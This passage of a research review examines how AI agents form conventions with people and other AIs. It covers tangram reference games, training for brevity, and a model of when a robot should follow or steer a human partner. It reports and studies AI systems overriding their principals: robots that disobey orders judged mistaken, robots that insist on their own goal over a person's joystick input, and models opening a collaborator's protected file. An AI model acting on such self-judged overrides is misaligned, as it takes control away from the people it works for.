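Two copies of a model have the same training, so they may describe a figure in the same words without having learned anything from each other. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) devised a control for this in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*. They compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents, at a high reasoning setting, with recordings of 42 human pairs. All the pairs described coloured tangram pieces on a board of 20.

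The control uses made-up pairs, or pseudo-dyads. To build one, a program matches rounds from one real pair with rounds from another that have the same target and come at nearly the same point in the game. Where possible, the matched rounds also have the same number of turns and the same outcome. The program then treats one speaker from each pair as partners. Both have described the piece before, but never to each other. Suppose one real pair calls a piece "the batman" and another calls it "the vase". The partners in each real pair share a name for the piece, but the speakers in the pseudo-dyad don't. If wording overlaps as much in pseudo-dyads as in real pairs, the partners' shared history can't have produced the overlap.

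In real human conversations, about one in five turns contained an expression that both partners used. The odds of this were almost seven times higher than in pseudo-dyads, whose members had no shared history. For GPT-5, the share was 97.9% in real pairs and 98.2% in pseudo-dyads. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agents succeeded through long descriptions and shared habits, without forming agreements specific to the pair.

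This control is a good idea, but it couldn't have detected much in GPT-5's conversations. Turns averaged about 59 tokens (words or pieces of words) for GPT-5 and 7 for people. Two descriptions as long as GPT-5's nearly always share some expression, so the score was close to its maximum with or without a shared history. When Wang and colleagues counted the shared expressions in each round, real pairs used slightly more than pseudo-dyads in the middle of the game. The agents also had little chance to develop names. A session ended as soon as a director revealed the target's label, so the agents referred to each piece only 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for people.

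The evidence on length is stronger. People shortened their descriptions by the second mention of a piece. Late in the game, they used about 30% as many content words as at the start, while GPT-5 still used about 90% as many.

Shared habits can't fully explain Jones and colleagues' result, though. Their GPT-5 pairs got only 56% right in the first block, so being copies of one another didn't help them much at first. Something in the history of the game raised their accuracy to 99%. If each copy came to rely on the other to keep using a particular 56-word description, that description was a convention despite its length. But the directors could also have learned from the history which details to mention, in which case a copy of GPT-5 that had never played would understand the later descriptions just as well. Using a fresh copy as matcher for the last block would distinguish these explanations.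 Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark made a similar change when they paired experienced directors with newcomers.

The falling accuracy of Zeng and colleagues' AI pairs may have more to do with keeping track of the task. In follow-up runs with reasoning turned on, pairs of GPT-5.2 placed between 92% and 100% of the baskets correctly in the fourth round, compared with 77% without reasoning. The difference is clear, although there were only one or two runs at each setting. Pairs that start above 90% also have little room to improve.

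Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a convention. Jones and colleagues look mainly for rising accuracy and consistent wording, while the other two groups also expect the partners to need less effort over time. In all three experiments, pairs of GPT-5 or GPT-5.2 without special instructions kept using long descriptions.

### Why people and models do badly together

People spend time and effort on every word they type. Language models have no comparable reason to be brief, but they easily can be when asked. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT agents told to develop an efficient language identified flags with 89% accuracy from descriptions about 10 characters long, compared with 79% when they used ordinary language of the same length.

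GPT-5 also describes pictures differently from people. Jones and colleagues had a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, sort the descriptions from their experiment. In human pairs, 68% were analogies such as "the ice skater" and 12% were geometric, describing the figure as a set of shapes. In GPT-5 pairs, only 5% were pure analogies, 38% were geometric, and most of the rest mixed the two. An analogy can be cut to a couple of words and still make sense, but a list of shapes becomes useless if the director leaves most of them out.

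Another possible cause is that models take too little account of which descriptions have worked. In Jones and colleagues' game, directors generally stayed closer to the earlier wording after a description succeeded than after one failed. The exception was GPT-5 when it directed a person. Its new descriptions were about as similar to the previous ones whether or not the person had understood them.

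Older models have shown related problems. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) found that pairs of GPT-4o agents often kept trying approaches that had already failed, and succeeded in only 34% of their tangram games. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) used a game without words, in which each member of a group submits a number and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. As human groups got closer to the target, more of their members kept the same number from one round to the next. In groups of DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.3, members kept changing their numbers, so nobody had a stable partner to adjust to.

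Jones and colleagues tested all three explanations at once in a second experiment. They wrote a "humanlike" prompt that told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They compared 39 people who played with this version of GPT-5, 39 who played with the original and 32 human pairs.

The prompt changed the habits it targeted. Messages in the mixed pairs became as short as those in human pairs, 53% of the descriptions were analogies, and wording now stayed closer to the earlier description when that description had succeeded. But accuracy improved only slightly and remained well below that of human pairs, and the improvement was barely statistically significant. The mixed pairs also still reused less of their wording than human pairs did. Even together, long messages, geometric descriptions and a weak response to success therefore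 seem to explain only a small part of the problem.

The experiment also makes it less likely that people were just holding back because they believed their partner was a machine. Of the people who played with the humanlike version, 59% thought it was a person, compared with 12% for the original, but this group still did much worse than human pairs.

Jones and colleagues suggest that people and GPT-5 interpret the pictures differently, so a figure that looks like a leaping dancer to one may not to the other. Two people share many interpretations, as do two copies of GPT-5. In trial games between copies, the humanlike prompt produced descriptions that were both short and accurate, which shows that GPT-5 can settle on a name like "leaping dancer" with the right partner. Zeng and colleagues' small follow-up tests fit this explanation. GPT-5.2 did worse with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 than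 with a copy of itself, and with Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell to 50% by the fourth round.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-5 doesn't see tangrams very well. At first it understood only 56% of the descriptions from a copy of itself, a poor score for partners that supposedly see alike. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because copies may make the same mistakes about a figure.

Neither fully explains why the mixed pairs failed to catch up. Partners can have a working name for a figure without seeing it the same way, as the pair with "your monk" and "my machine-gun" showed. In Jones and colleagues' game, players learned the right answer after every round, so GPT-5 could have remembered which figure a person meant by "the ice skater" even if it saw no skater. After four blocks of this feedback, the mixed pairs were still wrong about 30% of the time.

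### Understanding a term and using it

A model may understand a person's shorthand without using it. Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi tested the two abilities separately in *Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024), using an easier reference game with four photographs of ordinary scenes and records of people who had played it. As matchers, the models could often follow descriptions that got shorter with each repetition. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) describes this performance as close to human. As directors, the same models kept giving detailed descriptions after the detail had stopped being useful. The most effective prompt explicitly told them to make each message shorter and keep the same words.

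Zeng and colleagues' baskets were harder to tell apart, and GPT-5.2 was also poor at matching them. How well a model understands shorthand therefore seems to depend a good deal on the pictures, but models failed to shorten their descriptions in both easy and hard games.

This matters because people look for signs that a term has been accepted. If a person says "the ice skater" and the AI picks the right figure, the person knows it understood this time. But if the AI's next message calls the same figure "the shape with a diamond on top and a long triangle to the right", the person can't tell whether the name has stuck. A cautious person will go back to a longer description. Jones and colleagues found that people sent longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, though they didn't establish why. In most real work, the person wouldn't even learn after every message whether the AI had picked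 correctly.

### Training models to use shorter names

Models can learn to shorten their descriptions from examples of people doing so. Hua, Wang and Artzi used a program to search 2,000 television scripts for places where a character mentioned something at length and someone later mentioned it more briefly. For example, a character might first refer to "the woman who runs the bakery on Fifth Street" and later to "the baker". The program could make two kinds of training example from this. One taught the model to prefer "the baker" at the later mention. The other taught it to prefer the full phrase at the first mention, before anyone could know what the short name meant. The model also learned to write a special marker before anything that had come up earlier, which helped it distinguish later mentions from first ones.

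Hua and colleagues trained two fairly small models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on a reference game that used words instead of pictures. The director had to get the listener to choose one of four everyday items without naming it. A dustpan might be "the flat, rectangular thing with the handle that you sweep into". Each item came up six times. Over the game, the trained Gemma shortened its messages by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and the trained Llama by 14%, from 48 to 42. Both also became more accurate and introduced fewer new words. The untrained versions of these models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not shorten their messages, and often made them longer.

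Human directors reached about 17 characters, so a large gap remained. That figure leaves out 35.5% of the human games, in which the directors kept changing their descriptions. Hua and colleagues think these people misread the instructions. Excluding those games is reasonable if the aim is to give models a good example to imitate, but they suggest that an AI partner will meet people who don't keep to their own terms.

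Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, used no human conversations of this kind. They had a speaker model and a listener model play repeated reference games with sets of four pictures. For each target, the speaker produced four candidate descriptions, and the listener guessed from each one. Let *t*\* be the shortest description that led to a correct guess. The speaker learned to prefer *t*\* to another description *t* whenever

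*t* was longer than *t*\*, or *t* led to a wrong guess.

Suppose the speaker offers descriptions of 12, 9, 5 and 3 words, and the listener guesses correctly from all but the 3-word one. The 5-word description is then *t*\*, preferred to the two longer ones because it is shorter and to the 3-word one because it works. The lengths of earlier descriptions of the same picture don't affect this comparison. But both the speaker and the listener can see the earlier rounds, so a phrase that is too short to work in the first round may succeed in the third. The speaker therefore learns to start with detail and drop it later.

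The resulting model, based on Gemma-3-12B, then played with people. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and people's success rose by about 15%. Over a game with tangrams, its messages became 29% shorter and people's success rose by 27%. People responded faster to this model than to models without the combined training when a picture came up for the last time.

Both parts of the reward were necessary. A model trained only for success got slightly more correct guesses overall, but its messages grew 7% longer over the game. When a model trained only for brevity played with GPT-5-mini as the listener, accuracy dropped almost to chance. These results support the idea that language models are wordy because nothing in their usual training penalizes extra words.

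The tangram result is also relevant to Jones and colleagues' suggestion that people and models see the figures differently. People came to understand this model's short names well, so any such difference can be overcome, at least with four figures to choose from. But before training the model to be brief, Vaduguru and colleagues had used people's descriptions of tangrams to adjust the part of it that processes images. Without that step, the model couldn't produce distinct descriptions of different figures. The adjustment may have taught it to see tangrams more as people do, which would fit Jones and colleagues' explanation.

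In both training experiments, the model always chose the words. Vaduguru and colleagues' model made up names and people learned them, while the listener in Hua and colleagues' game was another program, GPT-4o-mini. Neither experiment shows whether a trained model would adopt a name a person invented.

Hua and colleagues' second test comes closer to answering this question. It used recorded conversations between a person and a human assistant, and the models had to complete the assistant's reply at a point where the assistant had referred to something again in fewer words. GPT-4o compared the two versions of Llama on 481 such replies. It judged the trained version's wording more concise in 135 cases and the original's in 46, and most of the rest were ties. But the conversations were about subjects such as social security and motor vehicles, so most of the terms were probably standard rather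 than invented.

### What newer models do

The results for people playing with an AI come from GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and a specially trained Gemma-3-12B, and later models may do better. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) includes three later models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, but its games are between AIs. One of these games is the cat-and-dog game from the work on off-belief learning. Two strangers who play it only once should give up 5 points to reveal the animal, because any code that used a light to signal the animal would be arbitrary.

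Many models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned it on for a cat. In one game, GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog, and each model's written reasoning described its own interpretation as the usual or natural one. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 paid to reveal the animal more often when they reasoned more. GPT-5.6 Sol paid far less often than the older GPT-5.2, so a newer model is not necessarily better at noticing that a signal is arbitrary and that its partner may interpret it differently.

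The models did better when a partner could work out a signal from the situation. They reliably solved the balcony game, in which Bob can infer from Alice's jump that the lever must release a trampoline. In another game, where players could link hints to guesses by meaning, models that chose their moves one at a time did about as well as people.

Hayler and colleagues also tried telling the models to avoid any signal that an equally good one could replace. This worked well in the single-round game, where the models now gave up the 5 points and scored reliably. In a ten-round version, the models could have earned more by establishing a code in the early rounds and using it later. With the same instruction, they kept choosing the safe option and never established a code. Hayler and colleagues point out that off-belief learning has the same weakness.

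## When does following beat steering?

An AI partner that adopts every convention a person starts may leave the pair using a poor one for the whole task, but if it always holds out for a better one, they may never settle on any. A simple calculation shows how the choice depends on how long the task is, how much better another convention could be, and how likely the person is to switch.

### A small decision model

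Suppose a person packs parcels with a robot. The person starts leaving fragile items on the left of the bench, and the robot learns to wrap whatever is there. With this convention, the pair packs 6 parcels a round. The robot can reach the front of the bench more quickly, so the pair would pack 8 if fragile items went there instead. If the two follow different layouts, the robot wraps the wrong items and the pair packs none.

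Let *u* be what the person's convention earns in a round, *v* what the better one earns, and *T* the number of rounds left. If the robot follows, the pair earns *Tu*. If it probes, it acts for one round as though the better convention were already in force, and the pair earns nothing in that round. The person then switches with probability *a*. If the person doesn't switch, the robot goes back to the old convention. On average, probing earns

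(*T* − 1)[*av* + (1 − *a*)*u*],

which is more than *Tu* only if

*a*(*T* − 1)(*v* − *u*) > *u*.

The left side is the expected gain from a switch, and the right side is the value of the round lost to probing. With ten rounds left, the robot should probe only if 18*a* is more than 6, which means the person must be more than one-third likely to switch. With four rounds left, 6*a* would have to be more than 6, which is impossible. Even if the person were certain to switch, the gain would only make up for the lost round, so following is always at least as good as probing.

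The robot may also be able to ask. If the person answers honestly and acts on the answer at once, the pair loses no rounds, only *c* parcels because of the interruption. The table gives the average totals when *a* is 0.5.

| Rounds left | Follow | Probe | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 21 | 28 − *c* |
| 10 | 60 | 63 | 70 − *c* |
| 30 | 180 | 203 | 210 − *c* |

With ten rounds left, asking beats following if it loses fewer than 10 parcels, and beats probing if it loses fewer than 7. Asking a short question will usually lose fewer parcels than wasting a round, so probing makes most sense when the partners can't talk, as in Hanabi, or when people can't say in advance whether they would switch.

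If the two conventions are equally good, *v* − *u* is zero and the robot should follow the human's convention, no matter how long the task is. Many improvised conventions are like this. For example, a pair gains nothing by switching from "the ice skater" to an equally short name for the same tangram.

### Relearning and misunderstanding

A person who switches has to unlearn a habit. If this costs *k* parcels, the robot should probe only if

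*a*[(*T* − 1)(*v* − *u*) − *k*] > *u*.

With ten rounds left and a relearning penalty of 6, probing is worthwhile only if the person is more than 50% likely to switch, up from one-third. With a penalty of 12, probing is never worthwhile. The person can probably estimate this penalty better than the robot can, which is another reason to ask.

A mismatch can also do damage. If wrapping the wrong things breaks goods worth 12 parcels, the robot has to recover 18 parcels instead of 6, and again no probability of switching is high enough. Probing is also risky in Hanabi, because a misunderstood hint can lose a life.

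The person may also misunderstand the probe. If they see the robot reach for the front of the bench, they may conclude that it has forgotten the layout and spend the next round teaching it again. If every failed probe uses up a second round this way, the average for probing with ten rounds left falls from 63 to 60, the same as for following.

An AI that keeps misunderstanding a person's private signal also has more reason to steer toward a standard one, even if the private signal would work just as well between two people. Suppose the robot misjudges what is on the left of the bench in one round out of five, but would never misjudge what is at the front. Following then earns 4.8 parcels a round, and the robot should probe if there is more than a one-in-six chance that the person will switch.

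A robot that probes or asks should generally do so early, because more rounds remain in which to benefit. The person may also be more willing to change then, since partners in the original tangram experiment did most of their negotiating early. But a robot that has just met someone knows little about why that person works in a particular way.

The model's least realistic assumption is that the robot knows *u* and *v*. If the front layout would really produce 6 parcels, the robot wastes a round. The model also treats switching as all or nothing, although people may change gradually or go back to old habits. It leaves out the person's trust in the robot and the colleagues who take over the bench on the next shift.

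### Following a good start and a bad one

Following also preserves the quality of the person's existing work, good or bad. *When Should AI Follow?* (Sen and Jakkaraju, 2025) explores this by simulating a human and an AI that each make a series of decisions. Each decision is either good or poor, and the joint score is the average of the two agents' shares of good decisions.

The human and the AI differ only in how they weight their past decisions. Each counts a good decision as 1 and a poor one as 0, and makes a good decision next if the weighted average of its most recent decisions is at least one half. The human gives newer decisions more weight, while the AI weights them all equally. After two good decisions followed by two poor ones, the human's weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, from oldest to newest, give an average of 0.3, so the human's next decision is poor. The AI's average is 0.5, so its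 next decision is good.

An agent that works second starts from some of the first agent's decisions. Sen and Jakkaraju got their highest joint scores when the AI followed a human who had done well. The average score for this arrangement was higher than the best score with the AI first. An AI that gives all past steps equal weight continues a good start, whereas a human who follows an AI soon forgets most of what the AI did.

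After a poor human start, an AI that faithfully follows the human repeats the human's failures. An AI that ignored the past and made each decision at random did modestly better, since about half of its decisions were good. But a poor human start followed by a random AI still ranked below a good human start followed by a faithful AI, and below an AI start followed by a good human.

These results depend heavily on the rules of the simulation. Sen and Jakkaraju acknowledge that the AI's advantage after a good start follows almost directly from its equal weights, and that real AI systems don't work this way. Selecting runs where the human did well also raises the joint score directly, because the human's decisions make up half of it.

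They also tested the order of work on real data, by predicting how share prices responded to 33,860 company mergers and acquisitions. In one arrangement, expert knowledge narrowed the choice of variables before a program refined the model. In the other, the program searched through all the variables and their combinations, then an automatic filter stood in for a manager choosing among the results. Nine of the ten expert-first models predicted later deals better than the program-first model. But the differences were tiny, and every model did slightly worse than predicting the past average.

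In both the simulation and this test, the partners' choices never have to match, so neither shows whether an AI should adopt a convention. They do illustrate the risk that an AI faithfully following its partner will entrench a poor way of working as easily as a good one.

### Defer to the person

The simplest standard is for the AI to do what the person prefers, because it is the person's task. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) calls this the leader-assistant model, in which the robot tries to learn the person's goals, including preferences about details, and adopts them as its own. The paper contrasts this with an equal-partners model, in which a robot that has information the person lacks may guide the person toward a better method.

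In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model a person who knows what they want but sometimes makes mistakes when giving a robot orders. The robot can obey every order, or it can use the orders to estimate what the person wants and act on that estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that always obeying is the best policy only if the person's orders are always the best ones. If the person makes mistakes, a robot with an accurate model of the person does better by sometimes disobeying. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can gain from this in the long run, but the more slowly it learns what the person wants.

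The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. The robot then disobeys too often, and can do worse than if it had always obeyed. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model makes the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should make robots err on the side of obedience for now. The packing robot could easily make this mistake, because it counts parcels, but the person may have chosen the left of the bench because reaching forward hurts their shoulder.

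Conventions strengthen the case for deference in one respect. In this model, a robot that rightly disobeys an order gets the benefit immediately, whatever the person does next. The packing robot, however, gains nothing from using the better layout until the person uses it too.

*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that deferring about who acts is different from deferring about what to do. In its game, a language model and a person each control a figure in a maze, and the team wins when either figure reaches the target. On every turn, the model can move its own figure, give the person the move along with a recommended direction, or leave the move entirely to the person.

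GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 27B always made the first move themselves when their own route was shorter or the routes were equal. When the person's route was shorter, they had the person move first 82.5% of the time. Command A+ behaved similarly. Whenever a model left the first move to the person, it also recommended a direction, which was reasonable here because the models could see the whole maze and the person could see only part of it. The only human players were four of the paper's authors, so the experiment is weak evidence of how other people would respond.

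### Avoid arbitrary conventions

Other-Play and off-belief learning follow a different standard, which is to use only conventions that a stranger could work out. This suits a first meeting. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of two robots about to collide. Swerving works only if they choose compatible directions, while slowing down needs no agreement.

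Some situations have no such option. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which two players must choose the same card out of five. Other-Play can stop an agent from learning "always pick green", but it doesn't give the agent another way to choose, and two players who choose at random match only one time in five. The researchers let each agent see which card its partner was attending to and trained it to respond, much as people follow each other's gaze. With unfamiliar partners, these agents outscored the alternatives in the card game and in two more complex games.

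A human partner's improvised convention can provide the same kind of signal. Once the person has started to use "green", the AI has evidence about what its partner will do next, so the choice is no longer arbitrary. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) observes that agents trained only to avoid such conventions fail with partners who use them.

The standard also assumes that partners have only the structure of the task to guide them. Hu and colleagues set up the problem so that players share no meaningful labels for their options, but people usually do share labels, along with a culture and often a history. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) argue that even when the rules make some conventions stand out, people don't always settle on them, because their own experience shapes what they choose. Avoiding arbitrary conventions is therefore a sensible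 rule when an AI introduces conventions to a stranger, but it shouldn't determine how the AI responds to conventions its partner has introduced.

### Seek the best convention both can manage

Sriraman and colleagues propose that an agent should look for the most effective convention its partner can follow. They compare the agent to a chef who joins a kitchen whose cooks have different skills. The new chef can fit in with the existing division of work, or suggest a better one in the hope that the others can adapt. If they can't, the chef should fit in. Agents can learn through training to probe whether a partner can adapt.

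The decision model applies this standard to a single choice, and the result depends heavily on what the AI includes in *v*. If *v* measures only parcels, the robot will press for the front layout even when the person's shoulder hurts, though the left layout may be better once *v* includes the person's comfort. The robot can measure parcels itself, but it will usually have to learn about comfort from the person.

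### Do what the two would have agreed

*Unwritten rules* (Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2014) argues that people coordinate without discussion through "virtual bargaining", which means acting on the agreement they would have reached if they had talked, as long as that agreement is obvious to both. In its simplest example, two players each choose "Hi" or "Lo". Each receives $10 if both choose Hi, $1 if both choose Lo and nothing otherwise. Hi is obviously right, but a player who tries to predict the other's choice reasons in a circle, because the other player is doing the same. The players can avoid this by asking what they would agree on, which is Hi.

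Misyak and colleagues also give a mathematical version. It rules out any agreement from which one player would profit most by departing in a way that harms the other. From the remaining agreements, it selects the one that maximizes

(gain to player 1) × (gain to player 2),

where each gain is measured from what that player would get without an agreement. If both would otherwise end up with Lo, agreeing on Hi scores 9 × 9 = 81 and agreeing on Lo scores 0.

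A virtual bargain can rest only on what both partners know and know they share. Misyak and colleagues describe two people carrying a table with wet paint at one end. If only one of them has noticed the paint, the arrangement that seems obvious to both will ignore it until that person points it out. The packing robot is in the same position if it alone knows about the faster layout. The person can't be expected to act on an agreement that depends on a layout they have never heard of, so the robot should follow the left layout or mention the faster one.

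Power affects virtual bargains as it does real ones. If a despot and a servant carry the table, both know without discussion that the servant will walk the longer way round. An AI assistant with no stake in the layout would presumably give way on matters of pure preference. Virtual bargaining is therefore close to deference in practice, except that the AI defers to what the person would choose after hearing what it knows.

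As in Lewis's account, precedent can settle a choice between equally good options. When no agreement is obvious, people start to talk.

Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, proposes virtual bargaining as a basis for AI that works with people. Virtual bargaining explains why strangers in the banana game could agree, without a word, that a token now marked the scorpion. But Chater sees a serious difficulty when one partner uses private knowledge, or clever reasoning that the other would miss, because the two will then imagine different agreements. People can assume that other people think much as they do, but an AI has less reason to assume this about a person, as GPT-5's poor results with human partners in the tangram game suggest.

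Other work, including *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), has proposed hypothetical agreement as a guide for AI behaviour more broadly. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) tested it with language models in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. In some of their cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone affected. For example, an AI agent has to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it can't reach. Models told to imagine a negotiation between the people affected gave the expected answer almost every time, but wrote the most text. Models told to apply ordinary rules wrote much less and did just as well on easy cases, but made more mistakes on hard ones.

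The researchers wrote the cases and decided the right answers themselves, and the cases concern permission rather than coordination. The test therefore shows that models can reason about hypothetical agreements, but it doesn't show that they would imagine the same agreement as a particular partner would. Levine and colleagues suggest that an AI should choose the method whose expected benefit most exceeds the effort it requires. For conventions, this would mean following the partner's in routine cases and imagining a negotiation, or having a real one, when more is at stake.

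### Where the standards disagree

The table shows how the four standards apply to the packing robot and to a repeated version of the ten-lever game, where the tenth lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1. The players still can't talk, but they see each other's choices after every round.

| Situation | Defer to the person | Avoid arbitrary conventions | Seek the best convention | Do what they would have agreed |
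|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pair has just matched on one of the nine equal levers | Keep to it | Pull the tenth | Keep to it | Keep to it |
| Only the robot knows that the front layout is faster | Use the left | Use the layout a newcomer would expect | Ask, or probe if it can't ask | Use the left until the person knows about the front |
| The person knows the front is faster but finds it painful | Use the left | Use the layout a newcomer would expect | Depends on whether comfort counts | Use the left |
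| The person keeps pulling the tenth lever | Pull it too | Pull it too | Try another if enough rounds remain | One of the nine, but it isn't obvious which |

In the first case, where the convention already works and can't be improved, three of the four standards favor following it. The other, avoiding arbitrary conventions, is a bad guide here because it discards a success that both players have just seen. The three standards disagree when the AI knows of something better, but asking the person a quick question largely removes the disagreement. The person still makes the decision, the AI learns whether they will switch, and both have the same information.

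When the partners can't talk, the disagreement remains. If the person keeps pulling the tenth lever, getting them to switch would add only 0.1 points a round, and the pair loses 0.9 points in the round when the AI tries another lever. If there is a 50% chance that the person will follow, the AI needs at least 20 remaining rounds for the attempt to be worthwhile. If the person is certain to follow, it needs 11.

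## How can an agent steer a partner, and what does it cost?

Steering is worthwhile only if the partner is likely enough to switch. An AI that has just met someone can't yet tell how likely that is, but it can find out by disagreeing a few times and watching what the person does. Roboticists have modelled this for robots that share a physical task with a person, and newer methods train game-playing agents to do it with many different partners.

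### Estimating how willing a person is to switch

Suppose a person and a robot have to carry a table out of a room. They can turn it so that the robot faces the door or back into the room. Facing the door is better because the robot's forward-facing sensors can then detect the exit, but a person who doesn't know this may start turning the table the other way. If they push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

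*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) presents a model for tasks like this. Each way of doing the task is a mode. When the person's mode differs from the robot's, the person switches to the robot's mode with probability α, called the person's adaptability, and otherwise keeps their own. "Bounded memory" refers to the assumption that the person judges what the robot is doing from only its last few actions.

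The robot can't see α, so it starts with a probability for each of several values, say 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and updates them after every disagreement. If all five are equally likely at first, the average is 0.5. If the person then keeps pushing their own way, which has a probability of 1 − α, the robot can rule out α = 1 and lower the probability of 0.75. The five probabilities become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the average falls to 0.25. After a second refusal, it is about 0.17. The packing robot with ten rounds left needed a chance above one third, so a single failed probe would be reason enough for it to go back to following.

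The robot plans its actions with these estimates. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) simulated the table task in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*. The team earned 20 points for leaving with the robot facing the door and 15 for leaving the other way, and each step of delay reduced the value by a tenth. If both ways take equally long, the 20-point exit is worth 16.2 points after two steps lost to disagreement, still more than 15. After a third lost step it is worth 14.6, so the robot would have done better to follow its partner from the start.

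The same model could describe the woman with the neighbour hint. The AI would answer her code with ordinary play and lower its estimate of α each time she repeated the code, though it could risk few such disagreements with only three lives to lose. But the model treats α as fixed for the whole task, and the person can only keep their current strategy or copy the robot. It leaves out people who grow irritated or try to teach the robot their own way.

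### What happens to performance and trust

Experiments with people have mostly favoured robots that disagree at first and then give way if they have to. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) reports that such a robot made teams more effective than one that only adapted to the person, and that people continued to trust it. In the 2016 work, people found this kind of robot more trustworthy than one that pursued the best strategy whatever they did, although the difference was barely statistically significant.

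In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues applied the model to a harder setting, in which a person directs a robot arm with a joystick. When two partners disagree about where to move a table, it stays put, so the robot has to take the person into account. But the robot controls the arm's movement, so if it were rewarded only for the result, it could ignore the joystick. The researchers therefore subtracted 0.32 points for every step in which the robot seemed to be heading for a different goal from the person's. The better goal was worth 11 points and the other 10, so about three steps of disagreement cancelled the advantage. Designers can make such a robot more or less insistent by changing the penalty.

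In the experiment, 51 people used the robot arm to clear two bottles from a table in each of three trials. Each person chose which bottle to take first, and the experimenters then made the other bottle the robot's preferred goal. The robot always went for its own bottle in the first group, always helped with the person's bottle in the second, and used the model in the third. In the third group, 12 of 16 people switched to the robot's bottle at least once, and 9 did so in the last trial. In the second group, 15 of 17 took their own bottle first every time, so the switching in the third group was mostly a response to the robot.

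People trusted the robot that used the model significantly more than the one that always insisted, and rated it 3.94 out of 5 on average. They trusted the robot that always helped slightly more than the one that used the model, but that difference was not significant.

The robot's bottle was better only because the experimenters had assigned it an extra point, so the gain in performance reflects only how many people gave in to the robot. The experimenters also warned people in the other two groups that the robot "has a mind of its own", but apparently didn't warn the people whose robot always insisted. The missing warning may explain some of that group's distrust. Each group had only 16 or 17 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust.

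### Telling the person

When a robot disagrees silently, the person has to guess what it is trying to do. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues let the robot speak as well, and added a second hidden number to the model, the probability that the person follows a spoken request. Someone who resists when the robot turns the table may still do what it asks aloud. At each step, the robot uses its estimates of both numbers to choose between turning the table and speaking.

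They tested this online with 151 people, who watched videos of the robot and clicked buttons to choose how to turn the table. The table's starting position made the worse direction look closer, so that people would tend to prefer it. A follow-up with 52 people tried a more confident wording.

| What the robot could do | People who switched to the better way |
|---|---|
| Turn the table, without speaking | 60% |
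| Also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| Also say "I know the best way of doing the task" | 90% |
| Also ask for a particular turn, as in "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |

The request clearly worked better than silence or the first of the two general statements. The difference between silence and "I think I know" was not significant, and neither was the difference between the two wordings.

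Trust in the robot that made requests was statistically equivalent to trust in the silent one. Nikolaidis and colleagues could not show this for the robot that said it thought it knew best, and they conclude that it failed to keep people's trust. Failing to show equivalence is weaker evidence than showing lower trust, but participants' comments support the conclusion. One person wrote "he thinks that he knows better than me", and another suspected that the robot "was programmed to oppose me".

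Neither general statement explained much, though, because the robot said that it knew best without saying why. The real reason was that it couldn't see the door properly from the other side. Some people who got a plain request worked out a reason like this ("it wanted to see the doorway"). In a 2015 driving study that Nikolaidis and colleagues discuss, drivers preferred messages such as "There is an obstacle ahead" and drove better with them, while messages that only announced what the car was doing made their driving worse. Drivers can check a message about an obstacle by looking at the road. The table experiment didn't test a reason that people could check, which might have worked better than the robot's claim to know best.

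### Training an agent to probe

A designer using the bounded-memory model has to list the modes and assign a value to each. In ConventionPlay, a method by Sriraman and colleagues, an agent learns when to probe by training with partners that differ in how much they can adapt.

The training has three stages. In the first, agents learn by self-play from different random starting points, and each ends up fixed on one convention. A program then groups them by their cross-play scores, because agents that do well and badly with the same partners probably share a convention. In the second, the researchers train adaptive partners, each with agents from at least two of the groups but never all of them, so that each learns to follow only some conventions. In the third, the final agent trains with both the fixed and the adaptive partners.

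The agent is rewarded only for the team's score, not for influencing its partner. But it can't tell at the start whether its partner is fixed or adaptive. If it always copies the partner, it does well with fixed partners but misses better conventions that adaptive ones could have followed. It scores higher by trying a good convention first and copying the partner if the partner doesn't follow. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play or CoMeDi, two of the methods used for comparison, have only met partners who keep to one convention, so they have no reason to learn this strategy.

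Sriraman and colleagues used three tasks:

- a matching game, in which two players try to choose the same one of eight actions, 20 times in a row;
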